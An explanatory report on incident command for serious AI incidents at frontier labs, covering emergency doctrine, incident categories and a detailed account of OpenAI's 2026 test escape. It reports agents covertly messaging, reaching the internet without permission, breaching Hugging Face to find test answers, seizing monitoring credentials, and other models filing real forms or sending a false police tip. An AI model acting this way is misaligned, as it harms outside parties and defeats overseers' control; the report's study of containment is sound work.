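# Who commands the response to a serious AI incident at a private lab

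## What it means to be in command of an incident

Command authority in an emergency is the recognised right to give binding orders to the people responding to it. At a house fire, the fire chief clearly has it. It is much less clear who would have it in a serious incident at a frontier lab, one of the private companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model might break out of its test environment. A thief might copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and that anyone who has them can use to run it. Or staff might discover that a model customers are already using is dangerous. Someone then has to decide what to shut down and whom to tell, and someone else may want to overrule the company.

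In the United States, where the leading labs are, the company commands its own systems as of December 2026. Several federal bodies coordinate or advise. An official who wants to make the company do something it has refused to do needs a specific legal power for that order, and being the agency "in the lead" does not provide one. This is the default, and it may not hold in a serious incident.

In November 2025 *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan had left questions about legal authority open. The following summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to the internet without authorisation. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS describe this as the first publicly known incident of its kind.

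### Four meanings of "in charge"

A chief executive, an FBI agent and a cabinet secretary could each truthfully claim to be in charge of the same AI incident, because each would be referring to different powers.

The most urgent power is the power to contain the model by cutting its network access, revoking the credentials it has been using, or shutting it down. At a lab, the lab's own engineers are the ones who can do this. The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA assume as much in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten recommendations from October 2026. ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since that autumn; it does not imply that a system surpasses humans.) The agencies ask the lab to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" before an incident and to use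 them during one.

Compulsory power is the legal power to make a company act, or stop, against its will. It comes from statutes and courts, and it matters when the company and the government disagree or when the company is too slow. The October recommendations are voluntary, so they confer no compulsory power. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the most detailed guidance the federal government has issued on securing the closed environments in which labs test models.

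Investigation means finding out what the system did and why, and building a case if somebody broke the law. It can conflict with containment. An engineer who wipes a server to stop an AI agent may also erase the record of what the agent did. This is perhaps why NIST, NSA and CISA put evidence collection in the same stage of the response as the shutdown, and list it first.

The remaining job, speaking to the public, also falls to the company under the October recommendations. It is the tenth and last practice on their list, after coordinating with the affected parties and notifying the government.

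The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which writes the national doctrine for disasters, distinguishes command from coordination. Its *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019), a handbook for mayors and agency heads, defines command as "directing, ordering, or controlling by virtue of explicit statutory, regulatory, or delegated authority." Coordinating means systematically exchanging information among people who may need it for their part in the response. An agency can therefore coordinate the response to an incident for weeks without gaining the right to tell a company's engineers what to do. The chief executive's power fits this definition of command awkwardly because it rests on ownership and employment contracts. That power is real, but it doesn't extend beyond the company.

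### The Incident Command System

American emergency services have worked for more than fifty years on who gives the orders when several organisations respond to the same incident. The system they use, the Incident Command System (ICS), was developed in response to wildfires. Over 13 days in 1970, fires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. They included the Clampitt and Laguna fires, which the Department of Agriculture (USDA) counts as the largest in the state's history up to then. Congress approved money for a better system the next year, and FIRESCOPE, a joint programme of local, state and federal agencies, designed it.

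The agencies were willing to cooperate in 1970 but lacked a way of doing it. The U.S. Forest Service recalls incompatible radios, different words for the same things, too many people reporting to one supervisor, almost no joint planning and unclear lines of authority. The worst problem, in its judgement, was probably that the objectives of the response were unclear or unspecified.

ICS then spread from fires to every other kind of emergency. A presidential directive of February 2003 created the National Incident Management System (NIMS), a common set of terms and procedures for all levels of government. ICS is the part of NIMS that governs work at the scene. FEMA's *An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* dates the first NIMS document to 2004 and the revisions to 2008 and 2017.

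A response under ICS normally begins with one incident commander, who sets the objectives and directs the work. At a California wildfire, this is often the first engine-company officer to arrive, according to Sierra Daily News' *Understanding Incident Commanders and Emergency Response Leadership in CAL FIRE*. That officer sizes up the fire and requests resources. If the fire grows, a more experienced commander may take over. In a transfer of command, as FEMA's training course *Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response* describes it, the incoming commander gets a briefing on everything essential to carrying on safely, and everyone at the incident learns who is now in charge.

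The organisation under the commander expands with the incident, with sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. Each person reports to only one supervisor. A supervisor should have about five subordinates, though FEMA treats that ratio as a guideline. In a large incident, the commander manages the organisation and leaves firefighting to others.

The head of the agency or jurisdiction where the incident happens usually delegates authority to the commander, though standing agency policy can also grant it. In FEMA's sample delegation letter, the signer gives the commander "the complete management" of the incident, holds the commander accountable for it, and lists priorities, with the safety of responders and the public first. The letter also limits the area in which the commander's team decides objectives, strategies and tactics to within ten miles of the incident.

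An incident commander thus has three of the four powers in some measure. The commander directs containment, approves what the press officer releases, and decides where investigators fit into the structure. The fourth, the power to compel outsiders, comes from laws that exist independently of ICS, which organises the authority people bring to the scene without adding any. FEMA's checklist gives senior officials the job of activating emergency declarations and evacuation orders, and FEMA suggests that a commander may want a lawyer on the staff to advise on whether an evacuation order is legal.

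### A fire with two owners

Where a wildfire starts determines which government is responsible for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Interagency Wildfire Response Framework*, although governments often agree that another one will fight the fire. Deciding who has authority is harder when a fire crosses a boundary between jurisdictions.

*Unified Command at Wildfires*, an article in the trade magazine Fire Engineering, uses the example of a fire that starts on US Forest Service land and burns into a city. While the fire is still on federal land, the city may send engines to help, but the Forest Service is in command. Anyone the city sends to the command post is an agency representative in ICS terms, who can decide how the city takes part and otherwise reports to a liaison officer. Once the fire reaches the city, the local chief has his or her own responsibility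 and should become one of the commanders. The article criticizes local departments across the country for letting themselves be "shuffled off as agency representatives" at this point.

The chief should join a unified command, in which several bodies with legal responsibility agree on one set of objectives and one plan. The Forest Service and the city each delegate authority to a commander. The two commanders work from one command post, set the objectives together, and approve a single action plan for each working period. They must also agree on one operations chief, who has full authority to carry out the plan's tactics, so a firefighter on the line still takes orders from one person. Requests for more engines go through one ordering system.

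A training exercise from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG, 2023) shows how agencies might divide the work of fighting a wildfire. The Forest Service takes the perimeter of the fire, and two municipal agencies protect the houses. The jobs depend on each other because if the forecast Santa Ana winds arrive before the perimeter is secure, the fire will threaten hundreds, perhaps thousands, of homes.

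Neither commander outranks the other. Each partner keeps authority over its own people and equipment, according to FEMA's *Unified Command*. The arrangement therefore suits partners who each have a legal claim and something to contribute, and who want roughly the same outcome, but neither can compel the other. If they deadlock, the dispute presumably goes up to the officials who delegated the authority.

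### Why a frontier lab fits badly

A wildfire's place of origin points to a government that should lead the response, but an escaped model's points to a company. That company has nearly everything a responder would need. Its engineers know how the model works and where it is running, its logs record what the model did, and its administrators can switch it off. CNAS found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. A city fire chief who joins a unified command brings engines and crews, but a federal official arriving at a lab on the first night would have to ask the company's staff to do almost everything.

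But the harm may fall on people with no connection to the company. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set. Their examples include breaking into a third party's computers, making unauthorised financial transactions and operating physical machinery. They also advise labs to set up a channel for affected outsiders to report these incidents, which implies that the victim may notice before the lab does. A bank that detects such a break-in can defend its own network but cannot turn off the model.

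CNAS also argues that private companies lack the national security expertise and commercial incentives to manage risks to the nation. The point about incentives seems too strong for the first few hours, since a lab whose model is attacking a bank has a strong incentive to stop it. It is more convincing later, when the lab has commercial reasons to avoid taking a profitable model offline for weeks on a suspicion or telling outsiders the whole story.

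The ten-mile boundary in FEMA's sample letter would not help either. It is useful to a fire crew, but stolen model weights could be running in another country before anyone had signed the letter.

There is also no agreed point at which a lab's internal problem becomes an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They warned that containment may not work if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Neighbours who see smoke can call the fire department, but when a model misbehaves inside a lab, the company may be the only party that knows, and it decides whether to treat the event as an incident.

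Unified command, in which a lab and the government would share command, is an obvious option. Oil-spill responders already share command with the company that spilled the oil. But each partner in a unified command must have its own authority, and it is far from clear what authority a federal partner would have at a lab.

Researchers and officials have known about the gap for some time. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the government to settle which departments and agencies would be responsible for what in an AI emergency. The AI Action Plan later called for AI to become part of existing incident-response doctrine. Ten months after that, in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon's slides for a NIST workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026), were still "sketching the problem space". NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), includes clarifying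 responsibilities among the developers, deployers and users of models in its list of future work. It does not specify which agency, if any, would give orders.

### The federal bodies involved

Six federal bodies come up repeatedly in any account of an AI incident:

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates crimes, including computer break-ins and the theft of trade secrets.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps organisations defend and restore their networks, and CISA (2025) drafted the update to the national cyber response plan, which counts the victim's own response as one of four lines of effort.
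- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence, and the October recommendations show it in a second role, with NSA (2026) advising organisations on AI incidents through its Super Intelligence Security Center.
- CAISSI, the testing centre described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* and formerly called CAISI, is the AI industry's main point of contact in government and evaluates models under voluntary agreements; NIST lists no power to give orders among its tasks.
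- The Department of Commerce is the parent of NIST, and so of CAISSI, and it also administers export controls on advanced technology.
- The Pentagon commands the military's cyber forces, and the NSA belongs to it.

Since October 4, 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, has sat above them. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that President Trump announced it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. As FEMA uses the term, coordinating does not include the authority to give orders. Geller also noted that CISA had no visible role in the project.

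## Deciding what kind of incident it is

How a lab classifies an incident in the first hours largely determines who else gets involved. If someone broke into the company's network, there is a suspect to find, and the FBI investigates computer break-ins. If a model escaped its test environment on its own, there may be no crime at all, and the people best placed to explain what happened work at the lab. If a routine test shows that a model could help somebody build a weapon, there has been no intrusion or escape, and it isn't obvious which agency the lab should call.

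The label also affects which laws apply. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require reporting only for events that meet their own definitions. A federal law, CIRCIA, will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents once a rule puts it into effect. That rule was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

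### Five types of incident

Suppose an intruder logs in with a stolen password and copies a model's weights to a server abroad. The original still runs as before and has not malfunctioned, but whoever has the copy can now run it without the lab's safeguards.

An outsider can also misuse a model without stealing anything. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

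A control incident can happen without anyone trying to cause trouble. In one Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

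Sometimes the incident is the discovery of a dangerous capability, which can happen while a model is doing exactly what its testers want. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026 that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models.

The remaining type is sabotage by an insider. An employee might train a hidden trigger into a model, so that it behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input and then starts sending out customers' data.

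NIST began with only two categories in the slides that Raunak and Cihon presented at its May 2026 workshop: attacks on AI systems, and harm from misuse or malfunction. Theft of weights belongs in the first, and so does most sabotage, since the slides list data poisoning there. The Claude Code espionage belongs in the second, but the working definition of that category required that an AI system had "caused harm". A dangerous capability that a lab finds in testing therefore fits neither category, and the visa applications barely fit.

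### What counts as a control incident

The October guidance closed part of that gap. Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an agent's significant uninstructed actions can count as a control incident even if they affect nobody outside the lab. The limits the agent breaches can be implicit, so the visa applications would qualify even if nobody had told the model to stay off live government websites.

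"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action, so the definition excludes an agent that obeys an attacker. The agencies' two examples are prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into material the agent reads, such as a web page, and an intentionally backdoored model, where somebody has built the instruction into the model itself. The insider's hidden trigger is a backdoor, so it would not be a control incident, although it could look exactly like one to an engineer watching the agent.

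The reasoning seems to distinguish the source of an incident from its target. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. If an attacker has hijacked an agent, the agent is a target first, and the lab should look for the attacker. If nobody told the agent to do what it did, the lab has to examine its own training and controls instead.

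The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. For example, an agent might find an unguarded route to the internet during a test, which an engineer closes before the agent uses it. Hoefer argues that near-misses are worth recording because a collection of them can show what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than what failed once in an accident.

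OpenAI's escape in the summer of 2026 tests these definitions well because it was a mixed case. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), OpenAI's researchers were running a security evaluation without enough safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. A security evaluation often involves telling a model to attack something, so in one sense the models had instructions. But the other company was presumably outside the scope of the test, so the break-in itself was uninstructed and OpenAI had a control incident. The other company had a cybersecurity incident, because an intruder was in its systems. The agencies expressly allow one event to be both. The two companies could therefore start with different procedures for the same break-in, and perhaps call different officials.

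The definition works less well when an agent does more than an attacker told it to. For example, a hidden instruction on a web page might tell an agent to send out one file, and the agent might then steal a password and copy itself to another machine unprompted. Under the guidance, instructed actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident, so somebody would have to decide which part of this episode was primary.

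Timing is a bigger problem in practice. Establishing whether anyone instructed the agent may take days of reading logs. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria for escalating an incident, partly because responders can rarely determine it when they first sort incidents by urgency. They point out that the World Health Organization's rules on reporting outbreaks apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Knowing whether an event was a control incident helps a lab fix the cause, but the lab would do well to raise the alarm without waiting to find out.

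### When an incident becomes a national-security matter

The US government rates the severity of cyber incidents on a scale from 0 to 5, which it introduced in July 2016 alongside the presidential directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination*. Level 0 is an "unsubstantiated or inconsequential event", as Risk and Resilience Hub quotes it. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Presidential Policy Directive Lays Groundwork for National Incident Response Plan*, a level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties, and a level 4 incident is likely to have a significant one. Level 5 is an imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives.

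CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* classifies an incident rated level 3 or higher as "significant", and the federal government may then form a special group to coordinate its agencies. Below level 3, the affected organisation resolves the incident alone or with routine help. An annex to the plan also ties the scale to the urgency of the response and the seniority of the officials who coordinate it.

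Level 3 does not require physical damage. In Federal Times' *White House issues cyber response policy*, an official named Gleicher says the theft and leak of Democratic National Committee emails would probably rate a 3.

The scale's test is what is "likely", so officials can rate an incident before it causes harm. They could give a 3 to a theft of model weights, for example, before anyone had used them. They would have to judge what the thief wanted and what the model could do in the thief's hands. The lab probably knows more than officials about what the model could do, but nobody may know much about what the thief wanted.

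A more basic limitation is that the scale covers only cyber incidents. The White House defined these as events on or through a computer network that jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks, the infrastructure they control or the information on them. Stolen weights qualify because the thief has breached their confidentiality. A model's discovery of a software flaw might also qualify, because the definition can include a vulnerability in a computer system that somebody could exploit. But a test showing that a model can help make a biological weapon would get no rating, because it does not jeopardise any computer.

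Control incidents can also score too low. The State Department said its systems were never compromised in the visa episode, so 0 would be a reasonable rating of the damage. But a responder would also want to know whether the same model would cross a similar boundary when the stakes were higher, and a rating based on one event's effects doesn't capture that.

Timothy Edgar of Brown University objected in 2016 that dividing cyber incidents into levels was of limited use because each incident is unique, Risk and Resilience Hub reported. That seems too harsh for ordinary cyberattacks, since officials need some way to decide whom to alert. The objection is stronger for incidents at frontier labs, which have few precedents.

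### Triggers that do not wait for harm

The alternative is to name events that are serious enough to escalate before anyone gets hurt. Gomez and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, an event had to cause harm in most cases to qualify under either SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. On their reading of SB 53, the theft of weights becomes a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger they found that clearly applies without confirmed harm is also in SB 53. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls.

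When model weights are stolen, it makes little sense to wait for harm before escalating, because the harm happens on other people's machines, perhaps in another country, where the company that noticed the theft is unlikely to see it. The authors argue for escalating early when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

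Gomez and colleagues propose immediately escalating three kinds of event: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the removal of model weights; and the developer's loss of control. The idea comes from the WHO's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. They tried their framework on ten incidents, escalating five, giving two a lower-level alert and discarding three. The Claude Code espionage was escalated immediately. The exercise is more useful for showing where the criteria fail than for estimating how often, because ten incidents are too few and other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

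Somani and colleagues also address loss of control in a report for the research organisation RAND, defining it as a breakdown of human oversight with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. This describes an emergency reasonably well but is difficult to use as a trigger, since someone must first recognise that oversight has failed. They found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs would be, although researchers have already seen deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, but do not specify when the emergency begins.

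Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a company write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. The case is a structured argument, made up of specific claims with evidence for each, that the model poses no national-security risk in public use. After release, an incident is "any event which weakens a claim" in the case, so a lab could identify one by checking events against the document.

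Suppose the company has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help someone with technical skills but no cybersecurity expertise attack critical infrastructure by intercepting its communications. It then discovers that someone is using the model for guidance in carrying out such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the company must report the event, whether or not the attack has caused a power cut.

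Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" death, disruption of critical infrastructure or certain other harms. If a model is about to amplify an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic, the staff on call may not know what could plausibly follow, especially if none of them knows about water systems. Comparing the event with a written claim should be easier, because the company did much of the thinking before release.

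Nuclear regulation provides a precedent. In 2024 a US utility notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a plant's secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in if the core melts down, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign that the core would melt down, but the utility had to report the event because a layer of protection was missing.

Ortega acknowledges most of the proposal's weaknesses. A company could reduce its reportable incidents by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests that a government body could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. There is also no standard for how much evidence "weakens" a claim. The most serious limitation is that the regime covers only publicly deployed models. It would probably have missed both the visa applications and OpenAI's escape, which happened during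 testing, although Ortega notes that companies could in principle also write cases for internal use.

The triggers give different answers in two situations where nobody has yet been hurt:

| Trigger | Someone steals the weights | A test shows a model can help make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Federal cyber scale | A cyber incident, but "significant" only if harm is likely | Not a cyber incident |
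| SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues read it | No | No |
| Gomez and colleagues' framework | Escalate immediately | Not until the model gives such help in real use |
| Loss of control, as Somani and colleagues define it | No, unless the model itself has escaped oversight | No |
| Ortega's national security case | Probably, if the case relied on the lab's safeguards | Yes, if the model is already public |

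### Who decides, and what a wrong label costs

As of December 2026, the lab is the first to classify an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to establish their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, and leave common scores to future work. The same event could therefore be rated severe at one lab and minor at another.

Three federal cyber centres jointly assess whether a cyber incident is significant. The 2016 directive links them to the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence. They can rate only incidents they know about, and neither the directive nor the October guidance lets them make a lab change its own classification of an incident. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, may eventually produce common categories. The Super Intelligence Force chose him in October to design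 a federal reporting process.

The lab has reasons to choose the milder label. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers see nearly all the early signs of most AI incidents and have the least institutional incentive to report them. Hoefer points out that a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. An engineer who writes "unexpected test behaviour" instead of "control incident" may sincerely believe that description is accurate, but it also saves the company a good deal of trouble.

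Under-classifying an incident leaves people outside the lab exposed to something they don't know about. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and informed the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. The delay was due more to late detection than to misclassification, but misclassifying the incident could have kept the police uninformed for just as long.

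A definition can also exclude an event that many people would expect a company to report. One of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined was an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Their framework excluded it because AI could have helped detect the danger but had not caused it.

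Over-classifying also causes problems. Ortega worries about false alarms that would bog down a government agency. Gomez and colleagues note that continuous, worldwide harms, such as psychological harm from chatbots, would permanently satisfy some of their criteria. Officials learn nothing from a trigger that is always on. Calling a malfunction an attack could also send investigators after an attacker who doesn't exist while the real fault goes uncorrected.

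If weights have been stolen or an agent is still active, rating the incident too low seems worse than rating it too high, because officials can stand down from a false alarm but nobody can reliably recall a copied model. For a minor breach of the rules inside a sealed test, a near-miss report is probably enough.

Even a lab that wants to choose the right label may be unable to do so alone. NIST's May 2026 workshop drew more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, and its agenda included a panel on roles and responsibilities "in the era of AI Agents". The resulting report, IR 8621, covers gaps in preparedness and response, but NIST's summary leaves the question of who is responsible for what to future work.

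Whether an incident counts as a control incident depends on what the operator told the agent to do. When a business runs an agent built on a lab's model, the business knows the instructions and the lab knows the model, so they may need each other's records to tell a malfunction from misuse. Sometimes neither the operator nor the underlying model is known. This was true of another incident that Gomez and colleagues examined, in which an AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed code change. The incident received an alert under the framework, but nobody can say whether it was a control incident without knowing the agent's instructions.

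## Containing the incident inside the lab

On July 5, 2026, OpenAI opened a security incident over the failure of an internal server. In May, employees had noticed that AI agents were using that server to leave each other messages and that some had reached the internet without permission, but the leaders handling the incident did not know this. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted its tests two days later. Within a week, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

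This escape is probably the best-documented case of a lab commanding its own response, because OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 with a timeline precise to the minute. Only OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face at its source, but nobody inside or outside the company seems to have realised until July 20 whose agents had carried it out.

### Six weeks of warnings

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, agents were supposed to have no internet access and no way to communicate. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first message between agents to May 12 and the first unintended internet access to May 26. An internal team saw examples of both in late May.

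On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. Responders traced the alert to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In its account of that day, OpenAI does not name the person they advised or any executive who heard about it.

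The agents kept going, and on July 4 their activity overloaded the server until it failed. The next day, responders investigating the outage found signs that somebody had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement server. On July 6 OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the server software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. The tests resumed on July 7.

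By then two groups inside the company had seen the message board, the team in May and the responders in June, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance were not "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time." Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. In its two accounts, OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart.

### The breach and the shutdown

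The agents were looking for answers to the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's postmortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents did a good deal of damage between July 11 and 13, running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloading four private code repositories.

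Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to OpenAI.

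On July 20, responders deleted accounts the agents had created and examined files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used for storage. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. From this, the two companies concluded that they were probably dealing with the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

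The shutdown widened over the following days. On July 20 OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and initially denied outgoing network access to every task in that research environment. By July 23 staff reported they had shut down all work involving the family of models most responsible and locked down the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down another saved version from the same family, which staff had missed and which was still handling a little traffic.

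OpenAI describes a company-wide response in which teams reported regularly to executives. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, independently reviewed the models' behaviour. Executives presumably approved the costlier shutdowns, though OpenAI names no one in its timeline.

### The training pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the announcement as a pause in "some" training. Eight days later, some model work was still on hold and OpenAI had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning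 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in late September, this time halting the training of its latest models. A spokesperson said training would resume only when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. OpenAI both set that condition and would judge whether it had met it.

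At that point the company was still reviewing logs going back to January to find out what its agents had done. The Australian government said OpenAI had taken 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national healthcare system. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the magazine that the known escapes belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, under test procedures the company had since dropped. On the day of the interview, however, OpenAI disclosed another case in which agents had reached the internet without permission, the first since it took preventive measures.

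Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, reported that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites that summer. Johnson reports that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. That is a guess, but these researchers are better placed than outsiders to see the logs.

### Preserve, stop, verify, resume

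NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their October guidance after these events, and the steps they recommend match the weak points in OpenAI's response fairly closely. They say a lab should collect and analyse evidence, shut down the unwanted activity, and then verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.

Preserving evidence usually falls to the responders on duty, who have to act before anyone senior joins the call. OpenAI's responders did this well. They saved the failed server's storage on July 5, and a set of preserved files led them to Hugging Face on July 20. The analysis was weaker. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board from the working system, and apparently nobody who would have recognised its importance studied the saved copy before the tests resumed.

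Stopping an agent can mean ending one test run, blocking the whole test, cutting network access or halting all training of a model. An on-call engineer can reasonably end a run alone. Halting training wastes expensive computing time and may delay a product, so executives will probably make that decision. On June 27 the on-call staff had grounds to end the run but advised against it, perhaps because attacks by agents looked normal during a hacking test.

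Labs can make some of these decisions beforehand. The agencies recommend setting out responses to defined scenarios in a control policy and enforcing it automatically. They also encourage "shut down policies" on when to take a model or a test offline, Johnson reports. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers respond to incidents, recommends drawing up a "containment decision tree" in advance. The tree should specify what the organisation can isolate without breaking its products, and the consequences of doing nothing. Estimating those consequences might have changed the advice on June 27.

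With an automatic shutdown, a tired engineer doesn't have to make the decision, but something still has to detect the problem. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing, because there is so much data to review. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. That warning seems right, although a human who reads a small sample of the logs will also miss things.

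Verification is difficult because a failed repair can look successful. After OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online on July 6, three early attempts to reach the internet through it failed, but less than two days later agents got through by another route. Whoever verifies containment should therefore try hard to break it, and should preferably not be the person waiting to restart the work. Reports of a shutdown also need checking, because a model version turned up on July 29, six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down.

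The agencies encourage labs to use independent outside auditors. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established incident-response firms. The criticism only partly applies to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike. All of these outsiders came in after the breach, and none could have caught the mistake of July 7.

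The agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after hearing about the relevant risks. Hearing about the risks matters more than seniority, because a more senior person with the same information would probably also have approved the July 7 restart. Since the breach, OpenAI has made restarts specific to each workload, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review. Some other industries give a regulator a say in restarts, but as of December 2026 an AI lab normally decides for itself.

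### Who can halt a model, and who can overrule them

Before the breach, OpenAI had not fully settled who decides what during an incident. One of the reforms in its technical report is to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents", meaning incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It covers decisions to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate notifying victims and approve a return to normal. OpenAI also plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each one is and which teams must join the response.

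OpenAI's stated reason is that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. CyberScoop reported that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend, as a failure of security. On July 5 the security team was handling the incident. A security team can close a hole in a server without investigating why an agent made it, and the new hole on July 8 suggests that the cause needed investigating too.

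OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, sits above the responders. It assesses safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, so it can urge a halt, but the leadership decides whether to order one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices.

The labs' published safety frameworks also keep decisions inside the company. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave final decisions to the chief executive or a delegate and allowed the board to reverse them. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave them to the chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer. It also committed the company to prepare procedures for pausing training and for restricting access to a released model in an emergency. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's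 Frontier Safety Framework sent plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal councils for approval. The companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

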